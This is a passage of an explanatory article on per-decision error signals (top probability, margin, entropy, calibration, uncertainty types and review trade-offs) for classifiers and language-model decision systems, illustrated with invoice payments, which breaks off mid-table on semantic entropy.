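# Margin, uncertainty and boundary flags: signals that show a likely error when a decision is made

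## What it means for a decision to signal its own likely error

A decision system is anything that scores a set of options and picks one. Examples include classifiers, language models choosing among listed answers, sets of hand-written rules, and people working with such tools. Before anyone acts on a choice, many of these systems can also output a number or warning that bears on whether the choice is wrong. This output is a *local signal* because it applies to one decision rather than to the system's overall record.

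Suppose a program decides whether to pay, hold for checking, or reject each invoice a company receives. It reads the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record, then gives each option a score, in this case a probability. One invoice gets 0.52 for pay, 0.41 for hold and 0.07 for reject, and another gets 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The program pays both, so a manager who sees only the choices cannot tell them apart. The top probability, which is the probability of the chosen option, is 0.52 for the first invoice and 0.97 for the second. The margin between the top probability and the runner-up is 0.11 for the first and 0.95 for the second. Either number could serve as a local signal. So could the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options, or a boundary flag, which warns that a case lies close to a point where the decision would change or outside the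 system's intended range.

Payment errors are common enough to make the example realistic. The US federal government estimated its improper payments for fiscal year 2025 at $186 billion, most of them overpayments, according to *$186 Billion Was Lost to Improper Payments Last Year* (2026), a post by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The program in the example is also plausible. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) compared language models with human reviewers who had to approve or dispute legal invoices. Experienced lawyers were the best human group, with an F-score of 0.720 (a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms), and even the weakest language models scored higher.

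In 2026 a type of model appeared that only makes this sort of choice. A *decision model* takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes how a shop might use one called Jev. The shop's code uses Jev to check whether a customer wants a refund and goes ahead only if the confidence is above, say, 85%. The developer is responsible for what the code does with the number. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, asks what a caller may conclude when such a model returns a department name and 0.97. Much of the answer depends on distinguishing the local signal from other things that resemble it.

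### Average accuracy, explanations and audits

Suppose the invoice program is right 90% of the time. That figure helps a company decide whether to buy the program, but it gives no reason to check the invoice scored 0.52 rather than the one scored 0.97, because it is the same for both.

An explanation does concern the single case. A clerk can check a reason such as "Pay, because the amount matches the purchase order." But the reason includes no estimate of how likely the decision is to be wrong, and a wrong payment can come with a plausible reason. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, separates explanation from confidence in its principles for explainable AI. One principle is to give reasons, and another is to operate only within design conditions and with sufficient confidence. Brom also measured how the two relate. He ranked the words of an input by their apparent importance to a decision,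 removed them in that order, and recorded how fast the probability of the chosen option fell. If the ranking is faithful to the model, the probability should fall sharply early on. The correlation between a decision's confidence and the faithfulness of its explanation never exceeded 0.38 in either direction, which is too weak to infer from a high probability that the explanation is faithful.

An audit can establish that a payment was wrong, which a probability cannot, but only after the money has been paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* reports that, in pandemic relief, some agencies rushed to pay without verifying applicants' identity or eligibility, and others reviewed payments too late to detect and recover the improper ones. A local signal belongs with the checks made before payment, but audits are still needed to test it because its accuracy can only be judged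 on decisions with known outcomes.

### What makes a signal useful

A local signal is useful if it arrives before the action, varies with error, and reaches someone or something that can act on it.

There may be little time to correct a decision before it takes effect. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review evidence that people often notice their own mistakes without feedback. In one experiment they describe, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and reported it by pushing a handle towards a target some 20 cm away. Participants occasionally started towards one target and then switched to the other, and these changes of mind corrected errors more often than they introduced them. The participants had already made a choice when they switched, but they had not completed the action. The invoice program has the same gap between choosing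 "pay" and releasing the transfer.

Whether a signal varies with error has to be measured, since a signal can seem reasonable and still fail to do so. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had a small language model answer 10,705 questions and state its confidence in each answer. The stated confidence took only eight distinct values and separated right from wrong answers little better than chance. No confidence cut-off produced a group of answers that was 90% right.

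A signal can also be timely and correct but have no effect. *TRACE* (2026) describes an AI agent processing a $45,000 invoice. When the agent looked up the supplier, the database returned "approved", "low risk" and a field stating that this supplier requires procurement review. Company policy did require that review for anything above $25,000. But the agent was following an outdated procedure, whose standard process for invoices under $50,000 had no step for checking the field and acting on it, so the agent continued towards payment.

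### Calibration and ranking quality

"Varies with error" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. A signal has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the decisions made with 80% confidence are right. It has good *ranking quality* if wrong decisions tend to get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual numbers are. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right decision has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

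Suppose the invoice program attaches 0.90 to every decision and is right on 90% of them. This signal is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone choose which invoices to check. Now suppose the program gives 0.60 to every right decision and 0.55 to every wrong one. These scores are badly calibrated, because the actual accuracy is 100% at 0.60 and 0% at 0.55, but a cut-off at 0.58 would find every error.

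Real systems come closer to these extremes than one might expect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports probes, small classifiers trained to predict when a language model's stored facts from different times conflict, with a calibration error below 0.02 and an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. Calibration error here means the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Alves and Vermeersch compared several signals on the same answers, 81% of which were right, and worked out what share of them a company could use without review if it wanted 95% of that share to be right:

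| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC | Share usable at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model (Laya) | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Trained probe on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

Of the three signals, the best calibrated is close to useless for this purpose, and the worst calibrated is by far the most useful. Some of the gap reflects training, because the probe was trained on graded answers to the same kinds of question, while the decision model ran as released. Nearly all the questions also came from a single reading-comprehension set, and on six other sets the probe's usable share fell to 20.7%, even with a new cut-off chosen on those answers. Despite these caveats, a well-calibrated signal can still be of little use for this purpose.

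Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With a sample of graded decisions, a developer can fit a rising curve that turns the old scores into better probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch did this for the probe, and its calibration error dropped from 0.22 to 0.006. The curve left the order of the answers and the AUROC unchanged, so this method cannot help a signal that puts right and wrong decisions in the wrong order.

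Withholding doubtful answers can discard many correct ones unless the uncertainty signal ranks answers very well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published values of AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 for language models on factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. The loss was about 28% at 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

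A signal is attached to one decision but gets its meaning from many. Brom stresses that calibration describes groups of answers, not any single answer. If the invoice program is well calibrated, a score of 0.52 means that roughly half of the decisions with that score are right. We don't know whether the decision on this invoice is one of them, which is the reason to look at it.

### Two sources of doubt

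A program's top probability can be low because the evidence is ambiguous or because its training didn't cover the case. Suppose an invoice reads only "consulting, October", and the supplier has two open contracts, one of which covers the work. The papers support paying and holding the invoice about equally, and the company's most experienced clerk could do no better with the same papers. Now suppose an invoice from a shipping agent lists charges for delays in port, and the program's training data contained nothing similar. Someone who knows the trade might be able to decide quickly whether to pay it.

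Researchers call the doubt over the consulting invoice *aleatoric* and the doubt over the shipping invoice *epistemic*. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge about those probabilities, which should shrink with more training data. Asking the supplier for a contract number will help the program with the consulting invoice, but more examples of vague consulting invoices will not. The remedy for the shipping invoice is more training data, or a reader who already understands such charges.

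The distinction matters for predicting errors because the usual method treats any high uncertainty as a sign of a probable mistake. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that this method fails on ambiguous cases. If the company would accept either "pay" or "hold" for the consulting invoice, the program's divided scores accurately reflect the case, and a flag for likely error is a false alarm. The paper also cites evidence that two common kinds of signal, agreement among repeated answers and agreement among several models, perform close to chance on ambiguous questions. With unfamiliar cases, the danger is a missed error, because the shipping invoice may not get a low score.

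*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty moves with the model and its inputs. Adding a second measurement to each case can separate overlapping groups, which reduces ambiguity, but it also spreads the same training examples over a larger space and leaves more of that space empty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, objects that the definitions conflict. When a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two that give opposite answers, its epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but very low if it means how many remain. For someone building an invoice program, the split is still a good guide to what to do next, but a poor basis for displaying an exact figure for each kind of uncertainty.

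### From flagged decisions to fewer errors

Suppose the program decides 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. A cut-off on the top probability flags 200 of the decisions, and 70 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The flags catch 70% of the errors. Of the 200 flagged invoices, 70 are wrong, or 35%, whereas about 20 would be wrong in 200 invoices picked at random. Of the 800 decisions without a flag, 30 are wrong, or 3.75%.

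The company has not yet avoided any errors, because that depends on how it handles the 200 flagged decisions. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the 70 flagged errors, which is 42, and leaves 28. The reviewer also spoils 5% of the 130 flagged decisions that were right, an average of 6.5. Including the 30 errors that had no flag, the total is 30 + 28 + 6.5 = 64.5, down from 100. Errors therefore fall by 35.5%, although the signal caught 70% of them.

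A worse reviewer could undo even that. With the same flags, a repair rate of 20% and a spoiling rate of 12%, there would be 30 unflagged errors, 56 unrepaired errors and 15.6 new ones. The total of 101.6 is slightly more than with no review. Of the flagged decisions, 130 are right and 70 are wrong, so review reduces errors only if the repair rate is more than about 1.9 times the spoiling rate. If only one flag in ten were justified, the repair rate would have to be more than nine times the spoiling rate. Good results on detecting errors are therefore no evidence about how well they are corrected.

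Most measurements of local signals cover only how well the signals detect errors. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, the cut-off accepted 62.1% of the answers, with 95% accuracy among them, and sent the rest to a review queue. In that queue, 43% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% overall. Per 1,000 answers, the queue would contain roughly 163 of the 194 errors. The experiment did not include a reviewer, so it is unknown how many of those 163 errors a person would have corrected, or how many of the 216 correct answers in the queue they would have made wrong.

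## Computing the top probability, the margin and the entropy

A decision system that returns a probability for every option has already supplied what a developer needs for three local signals. Write K for the number of options, and sort their probabilities from highest to lowest as p₁, p₂ and so on down to p_K, so that they add up to 1. Then:

- top probability = p₁
- margin = p₁ − p₂
- entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

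Here ln is the natural logarithm, so entropy is measured in nats. An option with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all options are equally likely. A low top probability, a small margin or a high entropy marks a decision as doubtful.

With two options, the three signals rank cases in the same order. The runner-up's probability is 1 − p₁, so the margin is 2p₁ − 1, which rises with p₁, while the entropy falls steadily as p₁ goes from 0.5 to 1. A decision with p₁ = 0.80 has a margin of 0.60 and an entropy of 0.50, and one with p₁ = 0.60 has a margin of 0.20 and an entropy of 0.67. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) makes the same point about active learning, in which a program picks examples for people to label next. With two classes, the program picks the same examples whichever signal it uses. Someone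 building a yes/no system can therefore use whichever signal is easiest to read.

With three options the agreement can break down. Suppose the invoice program scores two invoices as follows:

| | Invoice A | Invoice B |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, hold, reject | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Top probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Top two together | 0.95 | 0.75 |

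If the program is calibrated, both decisions have a 50% chance of being wrong. A is more doubtful by margin, but B is more doubtful by entropy.

The top probability can also conflict with the margin or the entropy. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images scored (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger margin, 0.32 against 0.21. The top probability conflicts with the entropy when the scores are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The first has the lower top probability and is nearly a tie between two options, yet its entropy is lower, 0.74 against 0.95, because the third option has almost no probability.

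### What each signal is good for

If the system is calibrated, the chance of error is 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the top probability. Suppose further that, for every list of probabilities the system can return, the error rate among cases with that list is exactly 1 − p₁. Then no other signal computed from the same list can do better at ranking wrong decisions below right ones, because p₁ already orders the cases by their true chance of error. The margin or the entropy can do better only where the error rate differs from 1 − p₁.

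In practice, a model's probabilities are off to varying degrees. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev's top probabilities with its accuracy on 279,925 answers from 22 datasets and found a calibration error of only 0.028. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev on questions with four options whose true probabilities can be calculated. Jev gave the most likely option 89% on average, when the true figure was 36%. So 1 − p₁ may be a fair estimate of the error rate in one use of a model and far too low in another.

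Even with badly calibrated probabilities, the margin may have no advantage over the top probability. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested two language models, Qwen and Jais, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Both models were heavily overconfident. On the English questions, Qwen's average top probability was 0.95, but it got 56% right. The top probability still had a slightly higher AUROC than the margin in all four combinations of model and language, by 0.002 for Qwen and about 0.015 for Jais. The result may not hold for other systems, because both models are small and Mariya measured the margin between the logarithms of the probabilities.

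The margin has a better record in active learning than the top probability or the entropy. *Benchmarking Multi-Domain Active Learning on Image Classification* (2023) found that it beat both in nearly all of its comparisons when each type of image had the same labelling budget. Those comparisons measured which labels improve a model most, so they don't show that the margin is best at finding the model's errors.

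The margin adds information about how to remedy a likely error. Together with the top probability, it gives the combined probability of the top two options, since p₁ + p₂ = 2p₁ − margin. Suppose a reviewer can always tell which of these two options is better but never considers a third. Review would cut the chance of error from 50% to 5% for invoice A, but only to 25% for invoice B, because the option the reviewer ignores has a 25% probability.

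The comparison needs a better judge or new evidence, though. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, repeated questions to seven decision models, offering only the two options that each model had ranked highest. Accuracy rose for four models, by up to 8.2 percentage points, and fell for the other three, by up to 9.8. In their wider set of tests, the second answer differed from the first mainly when the second-ranked option had a high probability, and the number of options hardly mattered. A small margin therefore identifies cases where asking again may change the answer, but the change can be for the worse.

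Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the options. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2.4 for invoice A and 2.8 for invoice B. Three equally likely options would give 3. A high value is a reason to go back to the evidence or escalate the whole case, instead of asking someone to choose between the top two options. Entropy can also separate cases that have the same top probability and the same margin. For example, the lists (0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10) have entropies of 1.03 and 1.17. *Active Learning with Point Supervision for Cost-Effective Panicle Detection in Cereal Crops* (2019) presents this ability as an advantage of entropy. However, if the probabilities are calibrated, the difference in entropy doesn't help predict errors, because both decisions have a 50% chance of being wrong.

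Because the maximum entropy grows with the number of options, K, developers often divide the entropy by ln K to get a value between 0 and 1, as in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026). On this scale A has 0.78 and B has 0.95. However, adding options with probability 0 lowers the normalised entropy even though the doubt is the same. For an even split between two options, adding eight such options lowers it from 1 to 0.30.

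The method a developer uses to obtain the probabilities can also change the entropy. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) used two procedures to get probabilities from Jev for the same 8,742 entries. Across two versions of the model, the average normalised entropy was 0.38 to 0.40 with one procedure and 0.58 to 0.62 with the other. A cut-off chosen for the first procedure would flag far too many entries under the second.

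### How much a margin reveals about the chance of error

Even when a system shows users only the margin, or a developer has stored nothing else, the margin limits what the top probability can be.

Call the margin m, so that p₂ = p₁ − m. The top probability is highest when the two finalists hold all the probability. Then p₁ + (p₁ − m) = 1, which gives p₁ = (1 + m)/2. It is lowest when all the other options tie with the runner-up, since none of them can exceed it. Then p₁ + (K − 1)(p₁ − m) = 1, which gives p₁ = (1 + (K − 1)m)/K. So

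(1 + (K − 1)m)/K ≤ p₁ ≤ (1 + m)/2

| Margin | Top probability, 2 options | 3 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.367 to 0.525 | 0.145 to 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.500 to 0.625 | 0.325 to 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.933 to 0.950 | 0.910 to 0.950 |

Invoice B's top probability is exactly at the lower limit for its margin, because its two losing options are tied. Invoice A's is near the upper limit for its margin. A wide margin nearly determines the chance of error, whatever the number of options, but with ten options a narrow margin of 0.05 is compatible with any chance of error from 47.5% to 85.5%.

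The same algebra shows how far overconfidence can inflate a margin. In the test from *General Decision Models*, the average probability on the most likely of four options was 89%, so that option led the next most likely by at least 0.79 on average. The true average was 36%, so the real lead was at most 0.14.

### Rescaled confidence

Several decision models return a "confidence" value in addition to the probabilities. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) lists Jev, GPT-6 Luna, Clef and Microsoft-Decision-1 among them. For questions that ask for one option from an unordered list, the documentation of TypeSafe AI, the company that sells Jev, gives this formula:

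confidence = (K × p₁ − 1)/(K − 1)

The result is 0 for an even split and 1 when one option has all the probability. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* that it does not depend on the runner-up, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both get 0.4. Invoices A and B both get 0.25. Solving the lower limit above for m gives the same formula, so the rescaled confidence is the largest margin that the top probability allows. With two options, it equals the margin.

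*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) notes that, for a fixed number of options, this confidence is an affine rescaling of the top probability. The rescaling changes the scale and starting point but not the order of cases. The confidence is misleading if someone reads it as the chance of being right, or applies one cut-off to questions with different numbers of options. A confidence of 0.85 corresponds to a top probability of 0.925 with two options, 0.90 with three and 0.865 with ten, so the chance of error at that cut-off ranges from 7.5% to 13.5%. The order of cases can also change when the number of options differs. A two-option decision with a top probability of 0.70 gets a confidence of 0.40, while a ten-option decision with a top probability of 0.60 gets 0.56, though the second is more likely to be wrong.

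When the options form an ordered scale, Jev uses another formula, which Imperatrice and colleagues describe. It divides the average distance of the probability from the most likely level by the average distance of an even spread from the centre of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1, with a floor at 0. Suppose the invoice program rates risk on five levels and puts 0.6 on the lowest. If the other 0.4 is on the next level up, the confidence is 0.67. If it is on the highest level, the confidence is 0. The top probability, margin and entropy are the same in both cases, because none of them depends on how far apart the options are.

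*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01. If they are rounded to the nearest step, a reported margin of 0.01 could mean a true margin anywhere between 0 and 0.02. The returned answer is also occasionally not the option with the highest probability. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found three such responses, two from Jev and one from GPT-6 Sol. Code that computes the margin from the sorted list will miss these cases, but subtracting the highest probability among the other options from that of the returned answer gives a negative number, which is easy to catch.

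### Margins measured in logits

Many classifiers and language models first compute a raw score for each option, called a logit. They turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Some developers take the margin between the top two logits, which equals ln(p₁/p₂). (The word "margin" can also refer to a case's distance from a decision boundary, which is a separate quantity.)

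A logit margin depends only on the ratio of the two top probabilities, not on their sum. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, while in another the leader has 0.30, the runner-up 0.15, and eleven others 0.05 each. The first case has the larger probability margin (0.20 against 0.15), but the second has the larger logit margin (0.69 against 0.41), even though its chance of error is 70% and that of the first is 40%.

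Changing the scale of the logits can also change how cases rank by top probability, a point that *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) raises about comparisons between models. Suppose case X has logits of 2.0, 1.9 and −10.0, and case Y has 3.0, 2.0 and 2.0. The top probabilities are 0.52 for X and 0.58 for Y, so Y appears safer. Developers often divide all logits by a constant, called the temperature, to reduce overconfidence. With a temperature of 4, the top probabilities become 0.49 for X and 0.39 for Y, so X now appears safer. The logit margins keep their order, shrinking from 0.1 to 0.025 for X and from 1.0 to 0.25 for Y. A rising curve fitted to the top probability preserves the ranking of cases, but temperature can change it when there are three or more options.

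### From labels to actions

So far the options have been answers, each either right or wrong. Often the program uses its estimate to choose an action. For example, it estimates whether an invoice is fraudulent, then pays it or holds it. One label can have a high probability even when paying and holding are almost equally good choices.

Suppose that paying a fraudulent invoice costs 100, holding a valid one costs 5, and paying a valid one or holding a fraudulent one costs nothing. The expected cost of an action is the sum of each outcome's cost times its probability. With a 4% chance of fraud, the expected cost is 0.04 × 100 = 4.0 for paying and 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 for holding, so the program should pay. The top probability is 0.96, for the label "valid", and the margin is 0.92, but the expected costs of the two actions differ by only 0.8.

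| Chance of fraud | Probability of "valid" | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of holding | Better action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.5 | 4.975 | Pay | 4.475 |
| 4% | 0.96 | 4.0 | 4.8 | Pay | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 5.0 | 4.75 | Hold | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 20.0 | 4.0 | Hold | 16.0 |

The two actions cost the same when the chance of fraud is 5/105, or about 4.8%. An estimate of 4% therefore leads to the wrong action if the true chance is 5%. At 20%, the label is much less certain, but the program should clearly hold the invoice, even though four in five such invoices are valid. A signal based on the label's margin would send the invoice at 20% to a reviewer before the one at 4%, which is the wrong order if the reviewer is meant to resolve doubt about which action to take.

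The same calculation works for any number of actions. The chosen action is the one with the lowest expected cost, and the expected-loss gap is the difference between that cost and the second lowest. The gap is in the same unit as the costs, so switching from euros to cents multiplies it by 100 without making the decision any safer. A gap of 0.8 is therefore small only in relation to costs of 5 and 100 and to the likely error in the estimates.

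### When the values are themselves estimates

Suppose the program must choose between paying a supplier early, for a discount, and paying on the due date. It estimates that paying early is worth 12 and paying on the due date is worth 10. The lead is 2, but both estimates depend on forecasts, so the true order could be reversed. The chance of a reversal depends on the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated lead.

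Call the estimated lead d and its standard error s. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Assume also a flat prior, meaning that before seeing the estimates, the company considered every possible true difference equally plausible. The true difference then has a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation s. The runner-up is better if the true difference is below zero, which has probability

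Φ(−d/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a lead of 2 and a standard error of 4, this is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. With a standard error of 1, it is Φ(−2), or about 2%.

The company would gain something from learning which option is really better, but only in the cases where it would then switch. If the true difference is δ, switching gains −δ when δ is negative, and there is nothing to gain otherwise. To average this over the distribution, write z = d/s and δ = d + su, where u is a standard normal variable. The company switches when u < −z. The part of the average that comes from d is −dΦ(−z). The part that comes from su is sφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, because the integral of uφ(u) up to −z is −φ(z). Adding the two gives

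expected gain = s × (φ(z) − zΦ(−z))

| Lead | Standard error | Chance the runner-up is better | Expected gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.04 |

The first two rows have the same lead, but settling the comparison is worth about 90 times as much in the first. A raw margin means little without its unit and error. In the third row the options are tied, but the estimates are precise enough to show that neither can be much better, so the company loses almost nothing by picking either. A signal based on the lead alone would still give this decision top priority for review.

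The relevant error is the error in the difference between the two values, which can be much smaller than the error in either value. If each value has a standard error of 3 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √18, or about 4.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both values depend on the same interest-rate forecast, most of the error cancels and the standard error of the difference is about 1.3. A developer can estimate this standard error by repeating the whole calculation with different data or different models and recording how much the difference varies.

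The flat prior matters most when the estimates are noisy. Suppose the company knows from experience that the true differences between such options average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. A measured lead of 2 with a standard error of 4 is then mostly noise, and the best estimate of the true lead is only 0.4. Compared with the flat prior, the chance that the runner-up is better rises from 31% to 41%, but the expected gain from finding out which option is better falls from 0.79 to 0.53, because large differences in either direction are less plausible. The formulas also cover only two options. With many options, the leader is often one whose estimate was too high by chance, and the third or fourth option may be the best.

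The same calculation applies to the fraud example. The gap in expected cost between holding and paying is 5 − 105q, where q is the chance of fraud, so any error in q is multiplied by 105. If the estimate of 4% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the gap of 0.8 has a standard error of 2.1. Under the same assumptions, there is a 35% chance that holding is the better action, even though the estimated chance that the invoice is legitimate is 96%. Learning the exact value of q would save 0.50 on average. Learning whether this invoice is fraudulent would save 4.0, the whole expected cost of paying it, so a phone call to the supplier could be worth eight times as much as a perfect estimate of q.

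## Getting probabilities from language models and decision models

The top probability, margin and entropy all need a probability for each option. A classifier returns these directly. A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so a developer has to decide how to get a number out of it. Four methods are common:

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per decision |
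|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of the option codes | Token probabilities | None: one pass over the prompt, with no writing |
| Ask for a stated confidence | Text of the reply | A short written reply |
| Sample several answers and compare them | Text of the replies, with random sampling on | Ten samples mean ten replies, plus the comparisons |
| Train a probe on the model's internal state | Internal activations and a set of graded answers | Almost none after training |

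*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared the first two methods with each other and with decision models. It tested eight released decision models from six families and four general language models. The tests covered 2,000 decisions about synthetic office work, such as whether to pay an invoice, and 800 messages to a virtual assistant, most of which matched one of 150 intents. They also included four social-science tasks, including predicting whether an online discussion would turn into a personal attack. All models got the same cases, questions and option descriptions in the same order, and the options had meaningless names such as o1 and o2. Another AI model provided the reference answers for the office work, so accuracy on those decisions measures agreement with that model.

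### Reading the probabilities of the option codes

Suppose the developer of the invoice program lists the options as A (pay), B (hold) and C (reject), and ends the prompt where the answer should start. The language model reads the prompt once and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The developer keeps only the logits of A, B and C and applies softmax to them. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses this method.

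Dividing each code's original probability by the total for all the codes gives the same result. If the model assigns 0.416 to A, 0.328 to B and 0.056 to C, the total is 0.80, and the renormalised probabilities are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07. Renormalising discards the remaining 0.20, which belongs to tokens that would have started some other reply, such as a request for the contract number. If the three codes had totalled only 0.02, in the same proportions, the renormalised probabilities would have been identical, so the total is worth storing as a separate warning signal.

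The method is simplest when each code is a single token. For longer codes, a developer has to add up the tokens' log-probabilities. Rafe and Das also included the token that closes the answer, so that the score for o1 doesn't include the probability of o15. Scoring the descriptions instead of the codes can fail badly, because the probability of an answer is split among its different wordings. On the assistant's 150 intents, switching to descriptions cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 78.2% to 10.5%.

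With single-letter codes, ordinary language models do about as well as Jev, a specialised product. Geuter and colleagues wrote a test of 2,352 questions that weights accuracy and calibration equally. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 79.6 without extra training, and Jev scored 80.1.

However, the likelihoods can be far too extreme. Geuter and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 finding that language models were reasonably calibrated after their initial training on text, but that later training to follow instructions could make them overconfident. Rafe and Das cite a 2023 finding that after preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, the model's token probabilities could be less well calibrated than the confidence levels written in its answers.

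Some current models still have this problem. In the tests by Rafe and Das, Gemma-4-31B gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of the office-work decisions, but only 74% of its answers were right. Rounded to two decimals, these probabilities all become 1.00, so no cut-off can separate them. Qwen3.6-27B did not have this problem, and its calibration error on the same decisions was 0.061, compared with 0.244 for Gemma.

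Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 may still rank decisions usefully if the developer keeps all the decimals. For two yes/no decisions with top probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999, dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 gives 0.85 and 0.95. Rafe and Das prove that raising every probability to the power 1/4 and renormalising has the same effect, so the developer doesn't need the logits. Temperatures fitted on separate questions reduced Gemma's calibration error from 0.244 to 0.064.

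### Asking for a stated confidence

The second method works with any model that writes text. Rafe and Das asked each language model for a structured reply with its best option and a probability for every option, or for only the five most likely if there were more than 20 options. A program then read the probabilities and rescaled them to add up to one.

Many replies did not follow the format. In 4,601 of Qwen3-14B's 10,004 replies, the probabilities did not add up to one, mostly because the model had used percentages. In 382 of 498 replies on a task with six emotions, Mistral-Small-24B wrote the option names in a form that the program could not match. Rafe and Das counted unreadable replies as an even split between the options, which gave Mistral-Small-24B an accuracy of 24.3%. Reading its option codes instead gave 45.4%.

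Neither method was consistently better calibrated:

| Model | Office work, stated | Office work, codes | Intents, stated | Intents, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.126 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.151 | 0.112 | 0.135 | 0.055 |

The numbers are calibration errors before any correction. Gemma had lower errors with stated probabilities on both sets and Mistral with codes, so a developer has to test both methods on the model in question. Codes were much faster for all three models. For a request with five office-work questions, Gemma took a median of 0.7 seconds with codes and 28 seconds with stated probabilities, because it wrote a separate reply to each question when stating probabilities.

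Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason first did not improve its results on the office work. Thinking mode cost almost nine times as much, while calibration error (0.129) and accuracy (72.1%, compared with 72.5% without reasoning) hardly changed.

Stated confidence can also be too coarse to rank cases, as it was for the small model tested by Alves and Vermeersch.

### Sampling several answers

A developer who can see only a model's text output can ask the same question several times, with random sampling on, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "pay", the agreement is 0.7.

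When the model answers with only an option, repeated sampling is a noisy substitute for reading the probabilities of the option codes. Ten samples estimate a probability of 0.52 with a standard error of 0.16. If the model picks an option 80% of the time, all ten samples will still give that option in 11% of cases. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because the option codes at the end of one chain of reasoning only give the probability after that chain, and a second chain may give another option an equally high probability. Repeating the question adds no information for most decision models, because they do not sample. The open decision models that Rafe and Das tested returned identical probabilities every time.

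Free-text answers are harder to compare, because two answers can differ in wording and mean the same. *Semantic entropy* deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning and then computing the entropy of the groups. Suppose the company asks which contract covers the invoice for "consulting, October", and gets ten answers:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The framework contract signed in March | 3 | Framework contract |
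| The March framework contract | 2 | Framework contract |
| Contract 114 | 1 | Framework contract |
| The audit contract | 2 | Audit contract |
| Contract 127 | 1 | Audit contract |
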